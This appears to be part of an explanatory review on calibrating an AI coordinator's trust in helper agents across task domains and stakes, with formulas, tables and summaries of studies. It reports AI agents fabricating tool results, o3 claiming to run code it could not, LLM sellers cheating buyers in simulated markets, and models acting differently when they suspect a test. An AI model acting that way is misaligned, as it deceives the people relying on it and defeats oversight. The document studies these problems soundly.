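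The more features the coordinator checks, the more likely it is that one will separate good work from bad by chance. Suppose it looks for a yes-or-no feature that separates the helper's two good summaries from its two bad ones. An irrelevant feature that is equally likely to be present or absent in each summary has a 1 in 8 chance of separating them perfectly. With twenty independent features of this kind, there is a 93% chance that at least one will.

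Liu and colleagues choose features by information gain, which measures how much a division reduces uncertainty about the outcome. This method can miss a rare but important domain. For example, one helper's 54 task outcomes have an entropy, or average uncertainty, of 0.56 bits. Separating queries from contracts reduces it only to 0.51 bits because just 4 of the 54 tasks are contracts, even though this division matters most when the next task is a contract.

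A sensible compromise is to start with a few broad domains, partially pool them, and split a domain only when outcomes from many agents show that its parts differ. With partial pooling, poorly chosen domain boundaries do less harm. If the coordinator separates leases from supply agreements and they turn out to be alike, the estimated weight between them will be high, so little evidence will be wasted.

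### When an agent fabricates a result

Mayer and colleagues' distinction between ability and integrity suggests that evidence about ability should count only in its own domain, while evidence about integrity should carry over to others. Suppose the coordinator finds in the logs that the helper reported a payment total from a query it never ran. If the coordinator records this as one more failed query, the query score falls from 46/52 to 46/53. With w = 4, trust in contract summaries then falls from 0.69 to 0.68, which is far too small a drop after learning that the helper invents results.

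The coordinator could instead keep one integrity score for the helper and a separate ability score for each domain. Trust in a summary would then be the chance that the helper really does the work multiplied by the chance that it gets the work right when it does. Suppose the 0.69 is the chance that a contract summary is right when the helper really prepares it. If the helper also invents one contract summary in five, all of them wrong, trust falls to 0.69 × 0.8, or 0.55. If it invents only query results, trust in contract summaries stays at 0.69. A coordinator that thinks these two explanations are equally likely should set its trust at 0.62.

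The discovery also means that the coordinator should recheck any of the 45 successful queries that it counted as correct only because the totals looked plausible. Until it does, it should not use them as evidence about anything.

How far the problem spreads depends on its cause. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research lab Transluce reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. If the helper has the same fault, the risk is in requests it cannot carry out, whatever their subject. It might be reliable when the database is working but invent a total when the connection fails, or invent the contents of an appendix when the file won't open.

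The coordinator can test this by giving the helper some contracts with missing appendices and seeing whether it reports the gap. If it does so ten times out of ten, the beta estimate of how often it would invent the contents falls to 1/12, or about 8%. The tests should look like ordinary work, since good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

Integrity does not always carry over between domains more than ability does. A tendency to invent missing results could affect every domain in which tools fail, but a bias towards one supplier would affect only work involving that supplier. Some faults of ability also affect many domains. A helper that confuses net and gross amounts will make the same mistake in a query and in a contract's payment terms.

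## How stakes change the decision to rely

The coordinator's trust in the helper's next contract summary is 0.50, 0.69 or 0.86, depending on how much the query record counts. The coordinator can't decide whether to check the summary from any of these figures alone, because the decision also depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Let p be the probability that the summary is right, L the loss from using a wrong one, and c the cost of a check that catches every error. Using the summary unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, while checking costs c whatever the result. Relying unchecked is therefore cheaper only if:

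p > 1 − c/L

Suppose a wrong summary costs $40 and a check costs $10. The threshold is then 1 − 10/40, or 0.75.

| Basis for trust | Trust | Expected loss if L = $40 | Expected loss if L = $200 | Largest L worth leaving unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract record alone | 0.50 | $20.00 | $100.00 | $20.00 |
| Contracts, partly pooled with queries | 0.69 | $12.30 | $61.50 | $32.50 |
| Contracts and queries fully pooled | 0.86 | $5.70 | $28.60 | $70.00 |
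| Query record, for a new query | 0.88 | $4.60 | $23.10 | $86.70 |

A check is worth buying according to either of the other two contract scores, but not according to the fully pooled score. If the helper's true success rate on contracts is 50%, a coordinator that uses the pooled score will save $10 per summary on checks but lose an average of $20 per summary as a result.

If the loss rises to $200, the threshold rises to 0.95 and the coordinator needs to check even the helper's queries, although it trusts the helper as much as before.

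A new helper that starts with a beta score of 0.5 and never fails needs more than L/c − 2 successes to pass the threshold. It needs three successes when L is $40, 19 when L is $200 and 999 when L is $10,000. Few agents will ever have a long enough record when errors are very costly, so looking for a cheaper check or a way to limit the damage is more practical.

Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches a share q of them, the threshold becomes 1 − c/(qL). With q at 80% and L at $40, the threshold falls from 0.75 to just under 0.69. The partly pooled score is now slightly above it, so the coordinator should use the summary unchecked. The summary is no safer than before, but the check is worth less because it misses errors. At L = $200 the check is still worth buying, though the errors it misses bring the total expected cost to about $22. If a lawyer would write a reliable summary for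 $20, the coordinator should hire the lawyer instead of using the helper.

### When the length of the record matters

When a trustor relies on a single summary and would lose a fixed amount if it were wrong, the length of the record behind the trust score doesn't matter. This is true even for a risk-averse trustor, because the summary is either right or wrong.

The length of the record starts to matter when several tasks depend on the same unknown success rate. Suppose the coordinator needs ten summaries and can't check any of them. It could use the helper with two good and two bad summaries on record, or another with 50 of each. It should expect five failures from either. But the chance of nine or more failures is 7.7% with the first helper and only 1.4% with the second, because the first helper's short record leaves a greater chance that it is bad at contracts, which would affect all ten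 summaries. A firm that could survive eight failures but not nine should choose the second.

Irreversible harm makes a short record more worrying in another way. If the coordinator can undo mistakes, it can start relying on a helper, watch the results and stop if they are bad. If the helper's first task is to delete customer accounts permanently, those results come too late to prevent the harm. The coordinator could instead wait a week while the helper runs similar queries on a copy of the database. What it learns could change its decision about a helper with four recorded outcomes, but probably not about one with a hundred.

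### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much a check or test is expected to reduce later costs, before subtracting its own cost. Suppose an unfamiliar helper is about to deliver ten contract summaries, each with $40 at stake. Experience with similar agents suggests the helper is equally likely to be good, getting 90% of summaries right, or poor, getting 50% right. The coordinator's trust is therefore 0.70, and without more evidence it should check all ten summaries for $100.

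If it knew the helper was good, it could use all ten summaries unchecked at an expected cost of $40. Finding out which kind of helper it has would save $60 half the time, so this information is worth $30. If only one summary were coming, the information would be worth $3.

Testing the helper on a contract with a known answer is less conclusive. One such trial is worth only $2, because a pass raises trust to about 0.76, barely above the threshold. Five trials are together worth about $18 if the coordinator relies on the helper after at least four passes. At $3 per trial, buying one would lose $1 on average, while buying five would gain about $3. An agent that considers only whether the next trial is worth its price could wrongly reject all five.

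With $200 at stake in each summary, the coordinator should skip checking only if the helper is at least 95% reliable. Even a good helper is 90% reliable, so the coordinator would check every summary whatever the trials showed. It shouldn't pay for trials, because their results couldn't change its decision.

Checks on real work also provide information. A check can catch an error, and it adds an outcome to the track record. Without a check, a clause missed in a summary may stay hidden for years. When more work of the same kind is coming, early checks can therefore be worthwhile even if trust is slightly above 1 − c/L. Experiments are needed to find out whether LLM agents run tests and checks when they are worthwhile.

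### Marsh's cooperation threshold

Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, made an early attempt to put stakes into a formula that software agents could use. He distinguishes general trust in an agent from situational trust, using the example of a brother whom he would trust to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane. An agent cooperates if its situational trust exceeds a cooperation threshold. *And so, to Calculations*, a later textbook chapter on the model, reduces this to two questions: how much trust you have and how much you need. The formulas are:

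situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

cooperation threshold = importance × perceived risk / (perceived competence + general trust)

Utility runs from −1 to 1 and importance from 0 to 1. General trust runs from −1 to just below 1, because Marsh thinks blind trust involves no judgement and so isn't trust. An agent estimates general trust from its experience with the trustee in similar situations. Optimistic agents use the highest past value, pessimistic agents the lowest and realistic agents the average.

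Suppose utility is 0.8, importance 0.5, general trust 0.6, perceived risk 0.5 and perceived competence 0.4. Situational trust is then 0.24 and the threshold is 0.25, so the agent narrowly declines to cooperate. Doubling the importance gives 0.48 and 0.50, and the agent still declines. Importance multiplies both sides and cancels out, so it has no effect on the decision. (The exception is a trustee the agent has never met, because Marsh uses importance to estimate a stranger's competence.)

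Marsh recognizes that importance can raise the threshold, when a job must be done well, or lower it, when a job is urgent and must be done somehow. For urgent jobs he suggests dividing by importance instead of multiplying by it. But importance is never more than 1, so dividing by it gives a threshold at least as high as multiplying does, which Marsh himself calls paradoxical.

His own tables show other faults. When an agent generally distrusts another and doesn't want a task done, general trust and utility are both negative. Their product is positive, so the agent can end up trusting the other with that task. If competence and general trust add up to zero, the threshold is infinite. If they add up to slightly less than zero, the threshold is negative, and a very untrustworthy agent becomes easy to cooperate with.

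The principle behind the model is sound. Marsh quotes Gambetta's argument that the threshold should be higher when misplaced trust would do more harm than going without the other party. In Gambetta's example, a soldier who walks about in view of the enemy during an unspoken truce needs to be extremely confident that the truce will hold. The rule p > 1 − c/L follows the same principle, but its inputs are a probability and two costs, which an agent can compare with what actually happens. It is much less clear how an agent could tell that an importance of 0.5 was wrong.

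### Limiting what an agent can do alone

Tomašev and colleagues would base an agent's level of authority on the stakes of its task. They would give agents standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. In fields such as healthcare, an agent would get access only for the duration of a task, with a human's approval where appropriate. If an agent fails at a reversible task, the coordinator can automatically pass it to another agent. If the task is irreversible and critical, the coordinator should stop the work or call in a human.

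They propose transaction caps for agents with little trust as part of "graduated authority", under which agents with a strong reputation work with little intervention. Under the reliance rule, leaving work unchecked makes sense only if L is below c/(1 − p), which suggests how high a cap should be. The last column of the table above gives this limit for the running example. The helper could run queries unchecked when an error would cost up to about $87, but could summarize contracts unchecked only up to $32.50. A single cap would therefore be too high for contracts or too low for queries.

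Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that the coordinator split up any task whose result is hard to verify until it can verify each part. This lowers the cost of checking, and so raises the level of trust needed to skip a check. If a $40 error costs $1 to rule out instead of $10, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.975. They suggest that short, predictable tasks with little at stake skip negotiation and verification, which would cost more than the work is worth.

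### Trustees that are honest until cheating pays

These calculations assume that the helper is as likely to succeed when the stakes are high as when they are low. That is plausible when success depends on ability, since a helper that misreads termination clauses will misread the same clause in a small contract and a large one. But a helper that chooses whether to be honest may choose differently when it has more to gain by cheating.

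Jøsang and Ismail conclude from the case of a fake painting on eBay that a reputation is an asset its owner can cash in through one large fraud. According to the prosecutors' account in CBS News' *Charged With Inflating eBay Prices*, one of three men added the initials "RD 52" to an unsigned painting from an antique store to make it look like a work by Richard Diebenkorn. The men then allegedly placed more than 50 fake bids, which drove the price from 30 cents to $135,505 before a Dutch buyer outbid them. Jøsang and Ismail write that the sale fell through because the buyer became suspicious, while CBS News reports that eBay cancelled it after finding that the seller had bid on his own painting.

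Good ratings for small sales are weak evidence about a large one. Suppose a seller earns $2 from each honest sale and expects a good reputation to bring in 100 more sales, so the reputation is worth $200. A purely self-interested seller will cheat whenever that would gain more than $200, and otherwise stay honest. After 100 honest $10 sales, the seller has a beta score of 0.99, which is about right for the next $10 sale but far too high for a $1,000 one. For this seller, small and large sales are different domains, even if the goods are identical. The p in the reliance rule must therefore be the probability of success at the stakes in question.

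Marsh saw that anyone who understands how an agent updates its trust can behave well for a while and then exploit the agent. He suggests that agents cut their trust sharply after a betrayal and warn one another, so that a trickster can deceive only one victim. But warnings work only if the trickster can't return under another name, and the men in the eBay case allegedly created more than 40 names. If the fraud is large, the trickster may also profit enough from a single victim.

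### Weighting feedback by value

Jøsang and Ismail's system can give more weight to feedback on more valuable transactions, so that small sales don't dominate a reputation. Suppose the seller in the example above cheats a buyer out of $1,000 after 100 honest $10 sales. If every sale counts equally, the fraud lowers the score only from 0.99 to 0.98. If every $10 of a sale's value counts as one outcome, the fraud counts as 100 failures and the score falls to 0.50.

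This warns later buyers but not the first victim, who would have seen a score of 0.99 either way. A larger unit could help. If every $1,000 counts as one outcome, the 100 small sales add up to one success, and the score before the fraud is only 0.67.

Gaur, Sharma and Bedi (2013), in *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce*, call this pattern of honest small deals and dishonest large ones the "value imbalance problem". Their solution multiplies each change in reputation by a weight that rises with the transaction's value x:

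weight = 1/(1 + e^(−λx))

With their example value of 0.001 for the constant λ, a transaction worth 100 has a weight of 0.52 and one worth 2,500 has a weight of 0.92. A transaction 25 times as valuable counts less than twice as much, and even a worthless one gets a weight of 0.5. In their case study, a seller is honest in five sales worth 700 each and then cheats in one worth 2,000. With the same λ, each honest sale would have a weight of 0.67 and the fraud 0.88. The fraud counts more than any one honest sale, but a seller could still build up a good deal of reputation through cheap sales.

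Weighting outcomes by value also distorts estimates of ability. Suppose the helper failed two of four summaries, with $200 at stake in one failure and $40 in each of the other three summaries. If every $40 counts as one outcome, the record becomes two good and six bad, and the score falls from 0.50 to 0.30. But the coordinator has still seen only four summaries, and the larger loss doesn't show that the helper is worse at reading contracts. Using this score in the reliance rule would also count the stakes twice, once in p and again in L.

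Weighting outcomes by dollar value can also make a score look far too certain. If every $10 counts as one outcome, a single honest $10,000 sale counts as 1,000 successes. Two colluding agents could create the same record by selling to each other.

A better approach is to store each transaction's value with its outcome and treat small and large transactions as separate domains, with partial pooling between them. If records from many trustees show that success doesn't depend on value, evidence from small transactions can count almost fully towards large ones. If sellers tend to cheat on large sales, that evidence should count for little.

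### LLM sellers who know more than their buyers

Sellers can cheat more easily when buyers can't tell what they need, as with car repairs or medical treatment. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated such markets using GPT-5.1 (November 2025) for both sellers and buyers.

In Erlei and Meub's experiment, each market had four sellers and four buyers. Every buyer had either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the sellers could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller $2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost $6 and solved both. A solution was worth $10 to the buyer. Buyers could instead stay out of the market and receive $1.60. Sellers posted a price for each treatment. They could then cheat by giving a buyer with a big problem the cheap treatment, by giving a buyer with a small problem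 the expensive one, or by charging for the expensive treatment while providing the cheap one. Erlei and Meub told some sellers to maximize their own payoff, some to care only about fairness and some to maximize the joint payoff of buyer and seller, and they gave the rest no objective.

In one-round markets with no rules against cheating, self-interested sellers and sellers with no objective always planned to cheat, and buyers avoided them. When a liability rule forced sellers to solve the buyer's problem, every buyer took part. The rule removed the buyer's risk of paying for nothing, though many sellers still overcharged.

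Another rule made sellers charge for the treatment they actually provided, so buyers could work out a seller's incentives from its prices. Sellers with no objective charged an average of $4 for the cheap treatment and $7 for the expensive one. They made a profit of $2 on the first and $1 on the second, so they had a reason to provide the cheap treatment every time. A buyer who expected this would gain only $1 on average, less than from staying out, yet every buyer bought. Self-interested sellers charged an average of $5 and $9. They made the same profit on both treatments, so they had no reason to prefer the cheap one, yet nobody bought from them. Buyers were right to stay away, because these sellers often planned to cheat anyway. But Erlei and Meub conclude that the buyers were reacting mainly to how high the prices were, not to the incentives behind them.

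Erlei and Meub also ran markets that lasted 16 rounds. In some of them, buyers could recognize sellers from earlier rounds. In theory, this shouldn't help if everyone is self-interested and knows when the game ends. Sellers have no reason to protect their reputation in the last round, so buyers expect cheating then, whatever happens in round 15. Sellers therefore have no reason to be honest in round 15 either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

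The self-interested sellers behaved as this theory predicts. Without rules against cheating, they gave the cheap treatment for nearly every big problem, whether or not buyers could recognize them. Sellers with no objective did so 87% of the time when buyers could recognize them and almost always when they couldn't. Among people in a 2011 experiment with nearly the same rules, the rate was 64% with recognition and 73% without. Telling the LLM sellers to care about fairness or the joint payoff cut the rate to 2–6%, though sellers who maximized the joint payoff lost money.

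Buyers did little to discourage cheating. Prices fell over the first few rounds, and by round four nearly all buyers were purchasing from self-interested sellers. Over the 16 rounds, the four buyers earned a total of $55 when they could recognize these sellers and $160 when they couldn't. They would have earned $102 if they had all stayed out. But with sellers that had no objective, recognition seemed to help, raising buyers' earnings from $103 to $184.

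These income figures are weak evidence about reputation because luck seems to have affected them heavily. The self-interested sellers cheated equally often in both conditions, and differences in prices and participation explain only about $12 of the $105 gap. The reported averages imply that the cheap treatment solved 69% of buyers' problems without recognition and 48% with it. That treatment solves only small problems, so buyers must have had more small problems without recognition, although the design made half of all problems small. The comparison for sellers with no objective has a similar imbalance, so the rates of cheating are better evidence.

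The simulations show that a buyer can respond to the price, which is part of what it stands to lose, while ignoring how the same prices affect the seller's honesty. They don't show whether LLM sellers would behave honestly in small deals to prepare for a large fraud, because the stakes were the same in every round. Sellers also had less reputation to lose than on eBay, since each buyer knew only about its own past dealings.

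## What calibrated trust is and how to test for it

A trustor can misjudge how good a helper is, which tasks it is good at, or when it has become worse. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) name these errors separately and describe cases of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

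### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between trust and capability. If a helper answers 90% of its queries correctly, a coordinator that estimates the helper's chance of success at 90% is well calibrated. A coordinator that estimates 99% trusts the helper too much, and one that estimates 60% trusts it too little.

Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose three helpers succeed 95%, 70% and 40% of the time. A coordinator whose trust in them is 0.93, 0.71 and 0.42 has good resolution. Another trusts them at 0.72, 0.68 and 0.65, which is correct on average but barely separates the best helper from the worst. A coordinator can also have good resolution and poor calibration, for example if its trust is 0.20 too low for all three.

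Specificity has two forms. One is functional specificity, where trust reflects how good the trustee is at each function. In the running example, a coordinator shows functional specificity if it trusts the helper at 0.88 for queries and 0.50 for contracts, but not if it uses the pooled score of 0.86 for both.

Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability over time or between situations. Suppose the helper's queries often fail during a nightly database update. A coordinator with temporal specificity trusts them less during the update and returns to its usual level afterwards, while one without it trusts them at 0.88 at all hours. But trust should follow capability rather than individual outcomes. A helper that is right 90% of the time still fails one time in ten, so a coordinator that sharply cuts its trust after each failure is mostly reacting to chance.

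### Good probabilities and good decisions

Forecasters use "calibrated" in a weaker sense. A trustor's probabilities are calibrated if the tasks it gives a 70% chance of success succeed 70% of the time. Suppose half of a helper's tasks are queries, which it gets right 90% of the time, and half are contract summaries, which it gets right 50% of the time. A trustor that always says 70% is calibrated in this sense, even though 70% is wrong for both kinds of task.

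The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, picks up this difference:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower scores are better. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of queries and 50% of contracts, and handles equal numbers of each. Predicting 70% for every task scores 0.21 on average, while predicting 90% for queries and 50% for contracts scores 0.17.

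Neither calibration nor the Brier score measures whether the trustor makes good decisions. Regret does:

regret = expected cost of the chosen action − expected cost of the best action

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) includes later consequences, such as the value of what the trustor learns from a test, in both costs. For a single decision, only the immediate costs matter. The table compares four trustors that work with the helper just described. An error costs $40 and a perfect check costs $10, which makes checking worthwhile for contracts but not for queries.

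| Trustor | Trust in queries | Trust in contracts | Brier score | What it checks | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.21 | Everything | $3 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.17 | Contracts | $0 |
| C | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.21 | Contracts | $0 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.17 | Everything | $3 |

A has calibrated probabilities but wastes money checking queries. C has poor probabilities but no regret, because its two numbers happen to fall on either side of the 0.75 threshold. C would lose money at other stakes, by checking queries needlessly if a mistake cost $60, or by using contract summaries unchecked if a mistake cost $30. D has the right beliefs but doesn't act on them.

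To compare decisions with different costs, Chu and Huang divide regret by the gap between the best and worst actions. With only two actions, every mistake scores 1, whether it costs $1 or $1,000, so an evaluator should also report regret in dollars.

### Telling good advice from bad

Research on how people use AI advice has another standard. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people for an answer, show them the AI's advice and then let them answer again. They calculate two ratios:

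- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues' ratios leave out cases in which the advice matches the person's first answer, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. An older method compares only the advice and the final answer, so it counts a person who gives the same wrong answer as the AI as over-relying, even if they had chosen that answer before seeing the advice. In their review of 22 studies, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found that ten used the older method and ten used Schemmer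 and colleagues' ratios.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, using reviews chosen so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Without explanations, people switched to correct advice 30% of the time and resisted incorrect advice 72% of the time. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, people switched to correct advice 39% of the time, a borderline significant increase, while their resistance to incorrect advice barely changed. Average trust in the AI, on a seven-point questionnaire, was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so the questionnaire did not reflect the change in reliance.

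A sensible trustor can score poorly on these ratios. Suppose a coordinator answers 60% of questions correctly on its own, a helper answers 90% correctly, and the coordinator can't tell which of the helper's answers are wrong. The coordinator should always accept the helper's advice, which gives it 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues recognize that nobody can screen out random errors. Yet they call reliance appropriate only if the pair outperforms both of its members, and this coordinator would only match the helper. The ratios also don't account for stakes, so they can't show whether an agent is more careful when errors would do more harm.

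### Ways of measuring trust

Questionnaires are the easiest way to measure trust, but they predict behaviour only moderately well even in people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. High trust on a questionnaire is also not a sign of carelessness. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53% of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 19%.

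Rating scales for LLMs can be ambiguous too. *When Agents Lie* (2026) prompts a model to rate each partner from 1 to 5, where 1 means the partner will definitely defect or lie and 3 means "uncertain". A stranger and a partner known to lie half the time could both get a 3.

Trust games measure trust with money instead of a questionnaire. In the usual version, the trustor has $10 and sends some of it to the trustee. The experimenter triples this, and the trustee returns as much as it likes. In 2024 Chengxing Xie and colleagues had LLMs play variants of this game as randomly generated human characters. Buyl and colleagues report that Xie's team found the LLMs behaved similarly to people.

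The amount sent is a crude measure of trust. A trustor that cares only about its expected payoff should send everything if it expects to get back more than a third of the tripled sum, and otherwise nothing. Trustors that expect 40% and 90% back should therefore both send everything. Generosity also affects the amount, since some people send money even when the trustee can't return any.

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured the expectation directly in 20 models. They showed a model five past exchanges and asked what share the trustee would return next time. They then simulated five new exchanges from its answer, asked again, and repeated this for 30 rounds. The influence of the first exchanges fades, so the answers settle around the model's base rate, which is what it assumes without evidence. Human trustees return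 37% on average. GPT-4.1's expectations were the closest to the human pattern, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected less. But the prompt described a behavioural economics experiment, so the models may partly have been recalling published results.

An evaluator can also ask an agent for the probability that a particular piece of work is right. The answer is easy to score against outcomes and keeps the agent's belief separate from the stakes, but as trustor D shows, an agent may not act on the probability it states.

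Offering an agent paid checks measures its trust through its behavior. In the game in *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), an agent can pay one coin to see a puzzle that a teammate has endorsed and solve it itself, and submitting a wrong password is fatal. Varying the price of a check would give a numerical estimate of trust. If an agent facing a $40 loss buys a check at $8 but not at $9, its trust should be between 0.775 and 0.80, assuming it minimizes its expected cost. An agent that dislikes risk might pay $9 even if it thought the work was 95% likely to be right.

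### How poorly the measures agree

Buyl and colleagues compared three of these approaches: a questionnaire, investment games and a test of how easily one model persuades another. In July 2025 they tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all much weaker than current models, and always paired each model with a copy of itself.

They tried to build trust in 24 ways. In eight, the trustee chatted with the trustor for three turns, for example joking with it or complimenting it. Six used prewritten conversations, such as one between creative collaborators. Five described the relationship in the trustor's instructions, and the other five combined such instructions with a live chat. The trustor had no way to check whether the trustee had ever actually helped it.

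The questionnaire had 18 questions that psychologists normally ask people in close relationships, covering dependability, faith and predictability. The 36 investment games had budgets of $10, $1,000 or $100,000. In the persuasion test, the trustee argued against the trustor's usual answer to 434 contentious yes-or-no questions and 1,225 comparisons of politicians. The trustee used the same arguments whichever trust-building method came first. The researchers scored each result as the change from the model's answer in a fresh conversation.

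Chatting raised the average faith score by 6.5 to 14.8 points out of 100, depending on the style of chat, but had little consistent effect on dependability. Investments rose mainly for Gemini, and at higher stakes several of the methods made DeepSeek invest less. Chatting had a clearer effect on persuasion. On the contentious questions, models changed their answers 16 to 18 percentage points more often after a chat, and 17 to 25 points more often when the trustor also had special instructions. Instructions that only told the trustor it was talking to another AI added about one point.

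Buyl and colleagues then checked whether the methods that raised one measure most also raised the others. Results on the two persuasion tasks correlated at 0.88, and results on the three questionnaire scales correlated at 0.34 to 0.64. Correlations between different types of measure ranged from −0.54 to 0.13, and 20 of the 21 were negative.

This is good evidence that the measures are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that they conflict. With 24 methods, only two of the negative correlations pass the usual test of statistical significance, and about one in 21 would do so by chance. The correlations also compare methods, averaged over three models, so they don't show that a model that reports more trust in a particular conversation will rely less on its partner there.

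The investment games measure how much a model trusts, but not whether its trust is calibrated, because the trustee had no track record and so there was no right amount of trust. In the control scores from Buyl and colleagues' 2025 preprint, where nothing was done to build trust, the models invested an average of 71% of a $10 budget, 62% of $1,000 and 60% of $100,000. This decline is not necessarily a sensible response to higher stakes. A larger budget raises the possible gain and the possible loss in proportion, so a trustor interested only in its expected payoff would invest the same share each time.

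### A test that crosses domain and stakes

To test calibration, an evaluator needs a trustee whose chance of success is known, such as a simulated helper. The trustor sees the helper's separate records on queries and on contract summaries, receives one new piece of work, and estimates how likely the work is to be right. The trustor then either uses the work unchecked or pays $10 for a perfect check.

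The evaluator tells the trustor that the helper's success rates in the two domains are independent, that each rate was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100% before any evidence, and that the helper doesn't know what is at stake. Under these assumptions, the beta score from the relevant domain is exactly the right level of trust, and the other record is irrelevant. The table shows the right action for each record and loss, with the expected loss from using the work unchecked in brackets.

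| Record in the task's domain | Correct trust | Error costs $20 | Error costs $40 | Error costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 right | 0.25 | Check ($15.00) | Check ($30.00) | Check ($150.00) |
| 6 of 10 right | 0.58 | Use ($8.33) | Check ($16.67) | Check ($83.33) |
| 17 of 18 right | 0.90 | Use ($2.00) | Use ($4.00) | Check ($20.00) |
| 98 of 98 right | 0.99 | Use ($0.20) | Use ($0.40) | Use ($2.00) |

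The helper's record in the other domain also takes these four values, and the new work can be a query or a contract summary. That makes 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 96 combinations. With 20 wordings of each, the test would need 1,920 decisions.

A leakage score measures how far irrelevant evidence affects trust:

leakage = (change in trust when the other domain's record goes from worst to best) / (change in trust when the task's own record goes from worst to best)

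The evaluator averages each change in trust over all four values of the record that stays fixed. Leakage should be 0, and it is 1 for an agent that pools everything. If a better query record raises trust in contract summaries by 0.15, and the same improvement in the contract record raises it by 0.60, leakage is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25.

An agent could also score 0 by always ignoring other domains, even when they matter, so the evaluator should run a second version in which the helper has the same unknown success rate in both domains. Leakage should be 1 in this version. If the helper got 2 of 10 contracts and 98 of 98 queries right, the correct trust in a contract summary rises from 0.25 in the first version to 0.92 in the second, and at $40 the right action changes from checking the work to using it.

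The second score measures the response to stakes:

stakes response = (observed fall in unchecked use between $20 and $200) / (correct fall)

In the table, the share of records for which unchecked use is right falls from 75% to 25%, so an agent's unchecked use should fall by 50 percentage points. An agent whose unchecked use falls by only 25 points, from 80% to 55%, scores 0.5, and a score above 1 means the agent overreacts. The agent's stated probability should stay the same as the loss rises, because the helper doesn't know the stakes. If the probability falls too, the agent is counting the stakes twice.

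Accuracy alone would be misleading. An agent that always checks and one that never checks are each right in 6 of the 12 cells, and both have a stakes response of 0. But the average regret per decision is $3.59 for the agent that always checks and $21.25 for the one that never does.

### Ruling out other explanations

An agent may check a helper's work because it checks everyone's. The leakage score and the stakes response compare an agent with itself, so a constant tendency to check largely cancels out. This comparison fails for an agent that checks nearly everything, because its checking hardly varies. Running the same model without the track record, as a memoryless baseline, shows how much it checks by default.

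An agent that calculates poorly can appear to have poorly calibrated trust. To check for this, the evaluator can rerun the test with the correct probability supplied, as Chu and Huang do for some of their scenarios, and again with both expected costs supplied as well. If the agent improves once it has the probability, it has trouble reading records. If it also needs the costs, it has trouble weighing the stakes. If it still chooses badly, calculation isn't the problem. A model may also pass because it was given a neat table of counts. A harder version would give it a log of past jobs in mixed order, so that it has to work out which ones are relevant.

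If the trustor can read the contract, it may accept a summary because it already knows what the contract says. The simplest fix is to withhold the contract until the trustor pays for a check. In tests of advice, Schemmer and colleagues address the same problem by collecting a first answer before showing the advice, but committing to an answer may make an agent reluctant to change it. With an LLM, an evaluator can get the first answer in a separate conversation, which the model won't remember. The model's answers can vary between runs, so the evaluator should ask several times.

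Labels can also affect trust. Chu and Huang cite a 2026 study by Sun and colleagues in which people and LLM judges trusted identical text more when it was labeled as written by a human rather than an AI. Neutral names such as "Agent K" avoid this. Domain names matter too, because a model may assume contracts are harder than queries regardless of what is in the records. Each domain should therefore have the better record equally often, and some runs should use invented task types.

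The model may realize it is being tested, and this is the hardest problem to remove. A grid of round numbers looks like a test, and Chu and Huang's prompt tells the model that the collaboration is simulated. A model might calculate carefully in that setting but accept a helper's work without checking it in an ordinary job. The evaluator could hide some of the same choices in long tasks with real tools and compare the results. Asking the model afterwards whether it suspected a test would help a little, though its answer might be unreliable.

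### Published tests that vary both

Chu and Huang's benchmark, a set of 324 scenarios with known best choices, is probably the closest published test to this design. In one scenario, an agent has to get three jobs done, first type X, then Y, then X again. It can delegate each job to a partner or pay for a backup that guarantees success but reveals nothing about the partner. The partner's result on Y is no evidence about X, and a software change after the first job alters the partner's performance only on X. Costs differ between scenarios, so the benchmark varies both domain and stakes.

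However, Chu and Huang break down their results by type of collaboration, how feedback works and stage of the task. An error rate for one of these groups could reflect trust carrying over from one domain to another, agents responding too weakly to the stakes, or something else. Their code is public, so an evaluator could separate these causes by rerunning the X-and-Y scenario while varying the results on Y and the losses on the final job.

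## What LLM agents do when checking has a price

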